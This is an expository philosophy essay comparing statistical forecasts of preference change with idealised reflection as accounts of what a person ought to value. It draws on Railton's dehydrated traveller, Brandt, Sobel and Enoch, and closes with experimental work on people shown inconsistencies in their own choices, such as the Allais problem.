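# Idealised reflection and statistical prediction as accounts of what one ought to value

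## Forecasting a person's values and correcting them

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what claims about value mean and what, if anything, makes them true. One of its questions is how a person can be wrong about what she wants. She can easily be wrong about means, as when she boards a train that does not stop in her town, but it is much harder to say how she could be wrong to want to get there. Two methods are meant to improve on her current wants. A forecast is a statistical prediction of what a person or group will prefer, or would choose if able, based on data about them or similar people. Idealised reflection is a real or imagined process that revises a person's values by removing contradictions and unjustified beliefs and, in stronger versions, ignorance. Some defenders of reflection add that only the values that survive it have any authority over the person.

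Suppose 100 people all rank a career above living near their parents at 30, and 70 of them have reversed the ranking by 50. Of these, 25 changed their minds because they learnt something. The other 45 changed through habit, or because the good jobs went to other people and they stopped wanting what they could no longer get. Another 30-year-old with the same ranking asks for advice. A forecaster tells her that she has a 70 per cent chance of putting her parents first by 50. A defender of reflection tells her to ignore that forecast and find out what the 25 learnt.

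From here on, a preference is a ranking of one option above another, whatever its source. A value is something a person takes to be worth wanting, so she can think she is mistaken about it, but she cannot think this about merely liking tea more than coffee. A value is binding if it gives her a reason that she does not lose merely because she stops wanting the thing. If the 30-year-old stops caring about her parents, she has certainly lost a preference, but if the value was binding, she has not thereby lost her reason to visit them.

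Learning is a change of preference that comes from new evidence or a corrected error. Drift is any other change, such as one caused by habit, pressure or adaptation to what is available. In the example, the split between 25 and 45 is stipulated. With real people, somebody has to decide what counts as learning and what counts as drift, which can be hard. A woman who is sick of her job after ten years of long weeks has probably both found out what such weeks are like and been worn down by them.

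### Three things to predict

What a person will prefer can differ from what she would choose if able, and from what she would want if someone corrected her errors. The forecaster's 70 per cent is about what people will prefer. Suppose one of the 45 prefers at 50 to live near her parents because no firm will hire her. If she were offered her old career back, she may take it. Her preference at 50 is real, but it is a poor guide to what she would choose if both options were available.

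An answer to the question about corrected errors is also a prediction, even though nobody ever meets the corrected person and the correction may never happen. Suppose the 25 all learnt that a parent's healthy years run out sooner than a child expects. What would the new 30-year-old want if she knew this too? We can't tell from the 25 alone, because some of the 30 people who never changed may also have learnt it and still preferred the career. If 15 of the 30 learnt it and none of the 45 did, then 25 of the 40 informed people reversed their ranking, or 62.5 per cent. If all 30 learnt it and again none of the 45 did, the share is 25 out of 55, or about 45 per cent, and the better guess is that an informed 30-year-old would keep her ranking.

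The plain forecast and the corrected one can therefore give opposite answers from the same data. Both calculations assume that the people who learnt the fact were otherwise like those who did not, which is doubtful, since someone who visits her parents often is more likely to learn it. A defender of reflection is also making a prediction, and a harder one, so she does not object to prediction itself. She disagrees about which changes of preference ought to count, and what justifies excluding the rest.

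### Reflective equilibrium and bad reasons

One obvious answer is that a change to a person's values counts as a correction if it makes them more coherent. Values are coherent when they support one another and do not contradict one another. Mutual support is required because unrelated values do not contradict one another either.

The best-known account of how someone might get there is reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described the idea, though not under that name, in a 1955 discussion of logic. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he held that people justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules, and justify the rules by showing that they agree with judgments about particular inferences. John Rawls carried the method into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts from her considered judgments, roughly those she makes when she is well informed,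 calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She looks for principles that account for them, and when a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one or the other until they agree. The 30-year-old may believe that people owe most to those who gave them most, but also that she owes her parents only a phone call a month. She can resolve the conflict by revising the principle or by deciding that she owes her parents more.

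Rawls distinguished narrow reflective equilibrium, in which a person only tidies up the judgments she began with, from wide reflective equilibrium, in which she also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about people and society. He favoured the wide version but doubted that anyone could ever complete it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes two ways to screen out bad beliefs before reflection starts. A modest screen bars judgments that are inconsistent or rest on an empirical mistake. A more ambitious one bars every unjustified belief. The two screens can remove different beliefs. Suppose a horoscope convinces the 30-year-old that her industry will grow for twenty years, and it does. Her belief is true, but she has no good reason for it. She also believes that her father is healthy, since his doctor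 examined him last month and found nothing, but he has an illness that the examination could not detect. That belief is justified even though it is false. A screen that removes only unjustified beliefs would remove her true belief about the industry and keep her false one about her father.

This result is awkward for those who hope that reflection will leave a person better placed to choose, and it gives them a reason to supply the missing facts as well. Doing so leads to full-information theory, the view that what is good for a person is what she would want, or want herself to want, if she knew all the relevant facts.

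Most proponents of reflective equilibrium refuse to screen beliefs in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they object that a thinker works out what counts as justified in the course of reflecting, so she cannot apply the answer before she begins. That seems right, but it makes the instruction "remove the unjustified beliefs" harder to follow and to check than it sounds, because the thinker must decide which beliefs are unjustified using the judgments she was hoping to test.

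### Standard and evidence

A predicted or idealised preference can be a standard, which makes something worth valuing, or evidence, which only indicates what is worth valuing. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, makes the same distinction between desires that ground what is good for a person and desires that merely track it. He quotes an example from David Enoch, a critic of idealised-desire theories. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to keep her watch charged, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. She would not have that reason if the watch's reading determined the time.

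With two methods and two roles there are four possible positions, and philosophers have not spread themselves evenly over them.

Hardly anyone explicitly defends the forecast as a standard. Its clearest statement comes from an opponent, G. E. Moore, in *Naturalistic Ethics* (1903), a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*. He describes a family of evolutionary doctrines on which the course of evolution shows the direction in which humanity is developing and "for that reason" shows the direction in which it ought to develop. On such a view, the trend makes the destination good. Moore then quotes Herbert Spencer, who wrote that ethics has for its subject "that form which universal conduct assumes during the last stages of its evolution". Taken alone, that is a claim about what ethics studies, so a reader can accept it and still deny that later conduct is better because it is later.

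A version for individuals is easier to defend. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* (Shemmer 2020) examines a principle that Sobel proposed in a later article: if a person will have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help her future self get it. Sobel is a subjectivist, meaning that he traces a person's reasons to her own desires, and he wants to explain why someone who is indifferent today to agony in ten years' time still has a reason to prevent it. The principle treats the 25 and the 45 alike, since a desire formed by habit is still a desire. If the 30-year-old is going to reverse her ranking, the principle gives her a reason to keep a home near her parents within reach for when she is 50, but it does not give her a reason to rank them first at 30.

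Shemmer rejects even that. He imagines that his future self will lose all his intellectual interests and live to accumulate wealth, and he asks whether he must now put time and effort into that self's success. He adds that Sobel saw this difficulty but did not answer it. Shemmer thinks it doesn't help to say that the future self is the same person, because a birthday ten years off is also his and he has no reason to celebrate it today. The rival subjectivist camp, in which he places Bernard Williams, Harry Frankfurt and Sharon Street, counts only present desires as basic sources of reasons. Its members must then say that the distant agony gives a person no reason unless something she cares about now connects her to it, which is also hard to believe. Shemmer's own view is that whether future reasons count in the present depends on how stable a person is justified in keeping her attitudes to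 her future.

By contrast, people treat forecasts as evidence all the time. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives the example of a choice between a lucrative job with eighty-hour weeks and a less lucrative one that leaves time for a family. The chooser realises that she would be glad to have taken the second, and concludes that she should take it. Harman thinks this reasoning is good when the later gladness indicates that the choice is best in all the ways the chooser should care about. Sometimes it doesn't indicate this. For example, an explorer may know beforehand that her expedition will turn up misleading evidence, which will convince her that she has made a great discovery and that the expense was worth it. She should stay at home, even though she would be glad she went.

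The reasoning can fail even when the later gladness is reasonable. A fourteen-year-old can predict that if she conceives a child now, she will love it and will not wish she had waited. Harman grants this but denies that it gives the girl a reason to conceive. If she waits, she will be just as glad of the child she has in her twenties, so the same reasoning would support both choices. Harman thinks there is also a deeper problem. Treating one's later self as an expert has some justification for beliefs, because beliefs are supposed to be true and the truth does not change. But reasonable preferences depend partly on whom a person loves, which does change. As a mother, she will reasonably prefer to have had her child because she loves it, but at fourteen she does not love that child yet.

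Harman's cases also show that "learning" and "drift" describe what caused a change, not whether its result is good. The explorer learns, since new evidence changes her mind, but that evidence misleads her. There is nothing wrong with the mother's change, even though it is drift because she has corrected no error. Anyone who wants to count the 25 and dismiss the 45 therefore needs to add that what the 25 learnt was not misleading. And even if the 45 have reasonable preferences at 50, it does not follow that a 30-year-old should already share them.

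Sobel lists Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Harsanyi, Rawls, Richard Hare and Peter Railton among those who developed or endorsed full-information accounts of a person's good, which use reflection as a standard. Enoch's watch example is an objection to all these accounts. If desires make things good, it is unclear why the desires should be improved first. The natural reason for improving an instrument is that there is already a right answer for it to give, and these theorists reject the idea of a right answer independent of desires.

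Sobel replies that we inform a desire to make sure that it responds to what the option is really like. Someone carefully testing which ice cream she likes best cleanses her palate between flavours and varies the order, so that lingering tastes such as toothpaste do not distort her judgement. These precautions do not presuppose a fact about her favourite flavour that is independent of her tastes. Enoch answered this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's reply is a good defence of correcting mistakes about the options, but a weaker defence of removing contradictions. A taster who prefers vanilla to lemon, lemon to mint and mint to vanilla may know exactly how all three taste, so cleansing her palate would not help her decide which preference to give up.

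Finally, David Brink, and more tentatively Norman Daniels, combine reflective equilibrium with moral realism, the view that there are moral truths which do not depend on anyone's attitudes. For them, an equilibrium can be evidence of those truths. They need not be very troubled when two people, or one person at two times, reach different equilibria, because evidence often conflicts. Someone who treats the equilibrium as a standard must say which of the two sets the standard, or accept that both do. Rawls, who is on Sobel's list for his account of a person's good, was more guarded about his own method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as calling it "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths, and he left open whether even one person has a single equilibrium.

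### The opening case for each side

The main advantage of a forecast is that it can be shown to be wrong. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 people a 70 per cent chance of reversing their ranking, about 700 should do so. If only 400 do, something was wrong with her forecast. She also does not need to imagine an all-knowing, perfectly consistent person. Sobel acknowledges that a common complaint against idealised-desire theories is that nobody could know much about what a person so unlike us would want.

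Reflection by actual people is not obviously a better method either. In a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. A 30-year-old who thinks hard about her parents may arrive at a new ranking that owes as much to accident as any of the 45 did.

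The defender of reflection can explain why a change was an improvement. The forecaster's figure would be 70 per cent whether all 70 had learnt something or none had. If employers stopped hiring anyone over 45, more people would give up on their careers and adapt. The figure might climb to 90, and the forecast could be just as accurate, but the new 30-year-old would have no better reason to think that living near her parents is worth more than she supposed. One of the 25 can tell her what she found out. The 30-year-old can then check it or decide that it does not apply to her, perhaps because her parents are 52 and planning to move in with her brother. She cannot argue with a percentage in that way. If what she hears changes her mind, she has her reason at 30, without waiting to see which group she would have fallen into at 50.

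## What a fully informed adviser would want: Railton's dehydrated traveller

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes a traveller called Lonnie who, unlike the 30-year-old, has nobody to ask about what he is missing and doesn't suspect that he needs to. Lonnie is ill in a foreign country, miserable and homesick, and he craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. He is also dehydrated, which is common among tourists, and people often can't tell that they are dehydrated from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and make the dehydration worse. Drinking plenty of clear fluid would soon make him better and would also ease his homesickness.

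Lonnie wants the milk. Railton hopes to explain whether it is good for him without treating goodness as anything beyond ordinary facts about Lonnie, his body and his surroundings.

### From Lonnie to Lonnie-Plus

Railton starts with what Lonnie actually wants. He compares wanting something to finding sugar sweet, because both reactions depend on what the thing and the person are like and on the circumstances in which they meet. But the mere fact that a person wants something does little to recommend it, since he might wish he had never sought it if he had known it better.

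Railton therefore imagines an improved Lonnie, called Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of his own body, psychology, history and circumstances. His imagination has no limits and he never errs in choosing means to his ends. His knowledge must be vivid so that he appreciates both how unpleasant Lonnie would find it to drink clear liquids and what would happen to Lonnie if he stayed dehydrated. Lonnie-Plus is an idealised adviser, a fully informed and rational version of a person, imagined as choosing on behalf of the actual one.

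Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want, or at least to seek, if he were in Lonnie's condition and circumstances. The answer is clear liquids. Railton doesn't ask what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because those wants suit Lonnie-Plus's own situation. Lonnie-Plus knows every street in the city, so he has no use for a map, whereas Lonnie badly needs one. Railton makes the same point about knowledge in general. Lonnie-Plus presumably wants no more of it, because he already has it all, but Lonnie would clearly gain from learning. Murphy (1999), who compares several theories of this kind, notes that only Railton's relies on wants about wants.

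This second step runs into difficulty if Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to want a litre of lukewarm water, because Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated and so would have no reason to form that want. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that a person's informed self cannot want her to want what it would be irrational for her to want. The informed self must have in mind some way for her to acquire the desire rationally, which limits it to what it could reliably convey to her. But water would help Lonnie whether or not anyone could explain why. Railton can avoid this problem with the words "or at least to seek", which allow Lonnie-Plus to want only that Lonnie act as though he had the want. Lonnie might drink the water simply because it came free with his lunch.

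Railton thinks the fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts that Lonnie-Plus would rely on, not because of Lonnie-Plus's wishes. These facts include the state of Lonnie's body, his tastes, his ability to acquire new tastes and the drinks within his reach. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. Someone who knew all the relevant physics might put the probability of a certain rate of decay in a lump of uranium at one in five. That figure would be right because of the laws of physics, not because she judged it to be right.

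In the terms of the last section, this makes Lonnie-Plus sound like evidence of what is good for Lonnie, although Railton's theory uses reflection as a standard. The comparison with uranium is imperfect because, on Railton's definition, a person's interests depend partly on their attitudes, whereas uranium would decay at the same rate even if no physicist cared about it. The facts about Lonnie's body give him an interest in drinking fluids only because they would lead an informed Lonnie to want fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. If an informed Lonnie would not mind being sick, the chemistry of Lonnie's body would be the same, but he would not have that interest.

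Railton also thinks that interests explain things that wants alone cannot. Tad, another traveller in the same condition, wants clear liquids. He drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie, who also does what he wants, remains listless. Tad improves because his want matches his interest, whether by luck or because he knew the standard treatment. The two men's beliefs about their interests would not explain the difference, since Lonnie may be as confident as Tad.

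### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing a person's desires without an adviser, through a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, and keeps the desires that survive. Loeb (1995) quotes Brandt's summary of the process as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Brandt wanted the reflection to be free of values, so nobody may tell the person what she ought to want. Lonnie would repeatedly picture the milk and then the cramps that follow it, until his craving either faded or clearly was not going to.

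Brandt thought that desires can go wrong in several ways. The simplest is that they rest on a false belief, as Lonnie's does if he wants milk because he thinks it will settle his stomach. Other desires generalise from an untypical experience, as when a child bitten by one dog grows up avoiding all dogs. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes the therapy as largely an attempt to undo such childhood associations, which form because two things happened together or because the child treated similar things as the same. If Lonnie's grandmother gave him milk whenever he was ill, he may crave it now for reasons unrelated to digestion. Brandt also distrusted desires that people pick up from parents and teachers without experiencing the thing itself, such as an aversion to a trade that the family looked down on. Finally, someone who lacked something early in life, such as affection, may go on wanting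 far more of it than he can enjoy.

Brandt's and Railton's accounts can have different implications for Lonnie. Velleman (1988) points out that Brandt's patient has to consider all the "available relevant information", which according to Murphy covers only established facts. If Lonnie had fallen ill in a century when no doctor understood dehydration, Brandt's therapy might not have changed his craving, but Lonnie-Plus would still have known about dehydration.

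Brandt's and Railton's accounts can also disagree when the facts are available. The craving that Lonnie's grandmother gave him might persist however often he thought vividly about the cramps. Brandt would then have to count it as a rational desire, even if Lonnie's wish to avoid the cramps outweighed it. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects more generally that Brandt is distinguishing psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, because undoing a piece of conditioning is not the same as reasoning. Brandt's defenders can reply that if a desire has survived exposure to all the facts, there are no grounds left for criticising it. But Lonnie might regard the craving as a nuisance. Asking what Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to want has an advantage here, because Lonnie-Plus can take into account that the craving won't go away and still prefer that Lonnie not act on it.

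### When only contradictions and bad beliefs go

Both of these tests supply facts. A weaker test, which removes only contradictions and unjustified beliefs, can give Lonnie a different answer.

Suppose milk has settled Lonnie's stomach every time he has been ill at home. His belief that it will do so now is false but well supported. He wants to feel better, believes milk will help, and wants milk, so his attitudes contain no contradiction to remove either. He therefore passes the test and orders the milk.

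Now suppose he got the belief from an advertisement and has no good reason for it. The test removes the belief, and with it one of his motives for drinking milk. But he may still want milk because it tastes of home, and that desire does not depend on any belief about stomachs. Either way, he still does not know that he is dehydrated, because the test can only remove beliefs and cannot supply new ones.

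Bernard Williams used a test that falls somewhere between the two. As Sobel explains, Williams required only that a person be free of false beliefs, not that they have full information. His best-known example is a man who wants to drink what he thinks is a glass of gin but is really petrol. Removing the false belief is enough to stop him. It would also stop Lonnie from drinking milk for his stomach's sake, but it would not lead him to clear fluids unless he also learned the truth about his condition.

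The philosopher Donald Hubin imagines a friend who knows little about finance, wants only to make as much money as she can, and asks him what to buy. She believes that a company called Megamotors is a good investment, but he knows that its shares will crash. Hubin thinks it would be perverse to tell her to buy them on the grounds that she believes in them, because she asked what would actually make money. Similarly, Lonnie wants to be well, and he can't find out how by making his existing beliefs more consistent.

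A defender of the weaker test can answer that it tests values, not ways of achieving them. Lonnie values being well, and that value easily passes the test. Clear fluids are only a means to being well, so he can look them up. This is a fair answer for Lonnie but a poor one for the 30-year-old of the last section. She doesn't know what twenty years away from her parents would be like. If she did, she might rank her parents higher for their own sake. Anyone who thinks the weaker test settles which of her values bind her must then accept that her ignorance helped to settle it.

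### Whether one mind could know every life

Lonnie-Plus needs to know only how two drinks would affect Lonnie's stomach. Defenders of idealised advisers have hoped for much more. Rosati (1995) explains that the idea is attractive because, if our informed selves knew what it would be like to live each of our possible lives, they could tell us which to pursue, even where the lives are so different that we cannot see how to compare them.

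J. David Velleman, Rosati, Loeb and Sobel doubted that anybody could have this knowledge. Sobel later defended full-information theories against Enoch, but in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) he concluded that the approach was unworkable. One of his examples was a first kiss. Suppose the adviser has to compare all the first kisses a person might have had. After the first few he is an experienced kisser, and can no longer find out what the next one would have been like for someone who had never kissed anyone.

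If the adviser forgot each kiss before trying the next, he would experience each one fresh. But to compare them he would have to remember them all together, and any one first kiss is likely to seem a small thing to someone who remembers hundreds. He could avoid this problem by reading about the kisses instead, but then he would lack the vivid knowledge that made him an authority.

Railton anticipated part of this worry. We already think there are fairly definite answers about how a person's desires would change if he learnt one more thing. If Lonnie learnt what the milk would do, he would no longer want his craving to move him to drink it. A large change in belief can be made up of many small ones, so a chain of such answers might tell us what he would want with full information. Railton adds that people with very different desires, such as those about careers, usually have very different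 beliefs too. He thinks that with a general theory of how beliefs and desires vary together, we could work out Lonnie's interests from facts about Lonnie, without the imaginary adviser.

That is a reasonable hope for milk and water, but the first-kiss objection is that some pieces of knowledge spoil the conditions for acquiring others, so taking them in one at a time does not help. A defender could require less of the adviser. Sobel notes that David Lewis required only a perfectly accurate imagination, which an adviser might use on the few lives that are seriously open to someone. The 30-year-old has perhaps five or six. An adviser who could imagine them well would still be useful to her, but it would be harder to claim that his preferences determine what is best for her, since he might have preferred a life he had not imagined.

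### What the adviser feels about Lonnie

Lonnie-Plus might also look down on Lonnie, and his feelings would then not be a good guide to what Lonnie should drink. Because he understands everything and Lonnie cannot tell thirst from homesickness, he may feel contempt for Lonnie and not much care what becomes of him. Or he may pity Lonnie so much that he would rather not exist than exist in Lonnie's condition.

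The wording of Railton's question deals with some of this. Lonnie-Plus is saying what he would want to want if he were the one with the upset stomach, so any contempt he has for other people is irrelevant. But he could still be horrified at the thought of becoming so ignorant, and Railton concedes that Lonnie-Plus may be psychologically unable to set aside his present feelings about himself or about Lonnie. Railton regards this as a problem of measurement. Even asking people about their ordinary preferences can change what they report, but that doesn't show they have no preferences. We need to allow for the interference and be cautious about the results.

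This reply works only if we can say what Lonnie-Plus's advice would be if contempt had not distorted it. An engineer can call a temperature reading distorted because the object would have had a particular temperature without the thermometer. Railton can point to the facts about Lonnie that the advice should rest on. But, as we saw, those facts amount to an interest only because of how an informed Lonnie would respond to them. If contempt is part of that response, Railton needs a further reason to leave it out.

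### Advisers who disagree

There may be more than one Lonnie-Plus, because the order in which Lonnie learns the facts can affect his advice. Suppose that Lonnie recovers and has to decide between travelling for the rest of his working life and going home to run the family shop. If an informed Lonnie first learns what the shop would be like, he may grow attached to the regular customers and then see a life of travel as abandoning them. If he learns about the travelling first, the shop may seem confining. Both versions end up with the same facts and neither contradicts himself, but they give opposite advice.

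Railton accepted that the adviser might find several options equally good for a person, since this only means that more than one life would be best. But when changes in belief are large, he says, his account depends on their order not mattering in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'". When the order does matter, each informed Lonnie thinks the other is making a mistake, rather than judging the two options equally good.

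One response is to follow whichever adviser keeps most of what Lonnie wants now. It is not obvious how to measure this, since one adviser might keep more of his desires and the other the stronger ones. Besides, the point of consulting an adviser was that Lonnie's present desires may be mistaken. Another response is to let the advisers vote. Suppose there are three advisers, and university is a third option. The first adviser ranks the options shop, travel, university; the second ranks them travel, university, shop; and the third ranks them university, shop, travel. In pairwise votes, each option loses to another by two to one. A different voting rule could break the deadlock, but Lonnie would have little reason to care about the outcome, particularly if the advisers on the winning side disagreed about why they were right.

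Under a recent proposal based on trusteeship, Lonnie should do what a particular informed self would want him to do, the one he would choose to be if he could survey them all. Like a trustee, who doesn't take orders from the person she acts for, this adviser would not simply repeat what Lonnie already wants. The ignorant Lonnie still chooses the adviser, but he can't make an ill-informed choice the way he did with the drink, because every candidate has the facts and is consistent. He also can't excuse every change of mind by switching advisers. If he chooses the traveller and buys a van, his informed selves next month will be versions of a man who has made that commitment and spent that money.

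This gives Lonnie an answer, but it may not give him a binding value. If he would choose the traveller after a good night's sleep and the shopkeeper after a bad one, what he has reason to do depends on how well he slept. Others accept that nothing about Lonnie settles which adviser has authority. He can imagine what each would say, learn from them and make up his own mind. That is sensible, but he is then treating the advisers as evidence, which gives up the claim that what they want makes something good for him. Anyone carrying out such a process would also have to choose the order of learning in advance.

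None of this should worry Lonnie while he is ill. Nearly all of his informed selves would tell him to put down the milk, however they learnt what they know. When they agree like this, there is no need to choose between them.

### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch's watch example comes from "Why Idealize?" (2005). The article's argument is more fundamental than these objections because it would apply even to a single adviser who knew everything and felt only goodwill. Sobel sets out the full argument as a dilemma. Subjectivists usually say that a person's good must suit her as she is, which gives them a natural reason to go by her actual desires. But that would make milk good for Lonnie, which is hard to believe. If they go by his informed desires instead, they get better answers but cannot explain why those desires should count.

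Enoch considers four explanations that a subjectivist might offer. The first is that information makes desires more reliable, which the watch example has already ruled out for subjectivists. The second is that informed desires give the right answers. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument but finds it insufficient, because many theories would give the same answers, and adjusting a theory until it agrees with what one already thought explains nothing.

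The third explanation, from Lewis, appeals to ordinary practice. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our desires more once we have. Enoch agrees, but he thinks we do this because we assume, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent fact about value and that imagination helps us find it. The fourth explanation is that ordinary thinking about value is confused and that informed desires offer a good replacement for it. Enoch concedes that his argument does not apply to this version. This is a large concession, because Sobel says that subjectivists, including Brandt, Lewis, Williams and Railton, have typically offered their theories in that spirit.

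Sobel's own answer, which also underlies his ice-cream taster example, is that the desire should be for the thing as it really is. He also imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be miserable. In a sense she does not want this marriage, because the one she wants is the happy one she imagines. Sobel borrows a phrase from Sidgwick, who held that the person should have "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting the thing would be like. This is a forecast of an option, unlike the forecasts of preferences discussed so far. As with the ice cream, whether life with this man would be good for her can still depend on her desires.

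Sobel also denies that a person's good must match her actual desires to suit her. If someone would love butter pecan ice cream but has never tried it, it suits her already. Visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse their advice because the resulting desires would not really be one's own. People also disown some of their actual desires, such as a craving they wish they did not have, so giving authority to all actual desires is an odd way to keep a person's good from being alien to her.

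Lonnie's case can't settle this dispute, because his mistake is only about means. He wants to be well, and the milk won't make him well. Hubin would say that this fully explains the case, because what counts is what a person actually wants for its own sake, and Lonnie never wanted milk for its own sake. Enoch replies that Hubin must then justify counting some actual desires and ignoring others, just as idealisers must justify the desires they prefer. This is too demanding, since if Lonnie wants milk only to feel better, he would himself stop wanting it on learning that it would make him worse.

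*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) presents a harder case. David is also miserable abroad. He is about to turn on the radio, which has only boring news, and does not know that there is a music festival near his flat. Listening to music would be good for him in itself, not as a means to health. Zhuang asks how we could know that an informed David would want his actual self to go. If we can know it only because we already know that music is good for David, the account is circular. If we know it because David is already a music fan, his good depends on his present state of mind, and the explanation leaves out people who have never heard music but would love it. If we know it because he would become a fan once informed, Zhuang doubts that this gives the actual David, who may feel nothing about music, any reason to go.

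Sobel's butter pecan example is a good reply to the last of these. A person who would love music if he heard it already differs from a person who would not, even if neither has heard any. Railton counts the ability to acquire new tastes among the facts that give someone his interests, so he can say that music already suits David. The charge of circularity is even weaker, because Railton can say there is a fact about what an informed David would want, whether or not anyone else can discover it. Zhuang considers this reply and objects that it leaves David's own desires unexplained. That is a problem if Railton hopes to reduce value to facts that do not involve anyone's attitudes, but a subjectivist is not committed to that reduction.

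Sobel therefore has a good answer to the charge that subjectivists have no reason of their own to want informed desires. But he accepts that an idealisation that cannot deliver the perfect forecast loses this justification, so the justification is only as strong as the replies to his own earlier objection about first kisses. It also does not help to choose between informed selves who all picture the options accurately and still disagree, or explain why an informed person's wants about his wants should have special authority. Sobel mentions that Michael Smith had made a similar complaint against theories that trace reasons to desires, since he saw no ground for preferring those second-order wants to whichever desire is stronger.

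### What a forecast would have told Lonnie

Suppose a forecaster has records of 100 homesick travellers with upset stomachs, 80 of whom bought whatever they used to drink at home. She gives Lonnie an 80 per cent chance of choosing milk. If she then recommends what he will probably choose, she recommends milk. Her forecast may be perfectly accurate, and it will count as a success when Lonnie drinks the milk, even though he feels worse.

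She could look further ahead. In Railton's story Lonnie gives in, drinks the milk and soon feels much worse. Still longing for something familiar, he sees a sign for 7-Up and buys several bottles. The next morning he feels far better. He has no idea why, but the next time he falls ill abroad he looks for 7-Up or something like it. After several trips he has come to want clear drinks and dislike milk when he feels this way. If she forecast what Lonnie will want after ten more trips, she would therefore recommend the same thing as Lonnie-Plus.

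Railton thinks this happens often enough to matter. People tend to keep the wants that turn out well for them, so he expects them to know their interests better as they gain experience, and people in similar situations to end up with similar values. This makes forecasts some evidence of people's interests, especially where the results of a choice come quickly and can be noticed without special knowledge. But he also says that a person's wants may be very far from his interests, and that someone may live a normal life without ever recognising some of his most important interests.

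In a variant of the story, the shop has no 7-Up but sells a sweet milky drink with a mild sedative in it. Lonnie sleeps well, wakes up a little more dehydrated and remembers only how comforting the drink was. After ten trips he wants it whenever he is ill, and the forecaster, who has seen the same thing happen to many travellers, predicts that he will. Lonnie-Plus would still want Lonnie to drink water, because he knows that Lonnie wants to be well and that the sedative is masking his dehydration.

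## What people do when shown their own inconsistencies

Lonnie-Plus is hypothetical, so nobody can observe his reflection. Philosophers describe idealised reflection by analogy with what real people do when they notice that their preferences conflict, think about them, and give one up. Economists and psychologists have shown people conflicts in their own preferences, usually between small gambles, and counted how many change anything.

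### Three ways to stop a money pump

The ice-cream taster from the first section preferred vanilla to lemon, lemon to mint and mint to vanilla. Suppose she is holding a vanilla cone and will pay 1 euro to swap any flavour for one she likes better. A trader offers her mint, and she pays. He offers her lemon in place of the mint, and she pays again. Then he offers her vanilla in place of the lemon. She pays a third time and has vanilla again, but is 3 euros poorer. Economists call this a money pump.

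The taster breaks transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers one thing to a second, and the second to a third, should prefer the first to the third. In practice she would probably see what was happening and stop paying. But refusing any of the swaps would go against one of her own preferences, so the pump still shows that something is wrong with them.

If someone prefers lemon to mint, mint to vanilla, and vanilla to lemon, the inconsistency doesn't show which preference is wrong. She can make her ranking consistent by reversing any one of them. Reversing the first gives mint, vanilla, lemon; reversing the second gives vanilla, lemon, mint; and reversing the third gives lemon, mint, vanilla. Every flavour comes first in one of these rankings and last in another. Telling her to change as little as possible doesn't help, because each repair takes one reversal.

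She could give up her weakest preference. That is sensible, but consistency doesn't require it, and it might be wrong. Perhaps she compared mint and vanilla carefully and found them close, but compared the other pairs just after brushing her teeth. Her weakest preference would then be the only one she had good grounds for.

### Arguing with people who break a rule

Transitivity is one of several rules, known as axioms, on which economists build theories of rational choice. Another is the American statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which holds that people should ignore any outcome that would be the same whichever option they took. Although this principle sounds hard to deny, many people break it when given a problem devised by the French economist Maurice Allais.

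Suppose someone is offered two choices between prizes that depend on which of 100 numbered tickets is drawn. In the first choice, she can take 1 million euros whatever the ticket, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, 5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and 1 million on the rest. In the second, one option pays 1 million on tickets 1 to 11 and nothing on the rest, and the other pays 5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and nothing on any other. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of 5 million in the second. But the two choices are identical on tickets 1 to 11, and tickets 12 to 100 make no difference to either choice, since both options pay the same on them.

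Savage made the common pair of choices himself and then reversed one of them. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) quotes his comment that in doing so "I have corrected an error". He granted that preferences are entirely subjective and so in one sense cannot be wrong, but thought they could be in a subtler sense.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow him. They gave subjects arguments for and against the principle and let them choose again. Those who had broken it tended to keep breaking it. However, the study had only 29 subjects, and the gambles were imaginary. Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, repeated the test with 147 people who could win real money and got the same result. It is therefore unlikely that the earlier subjects kept breaking the principle only because they could not win real money.

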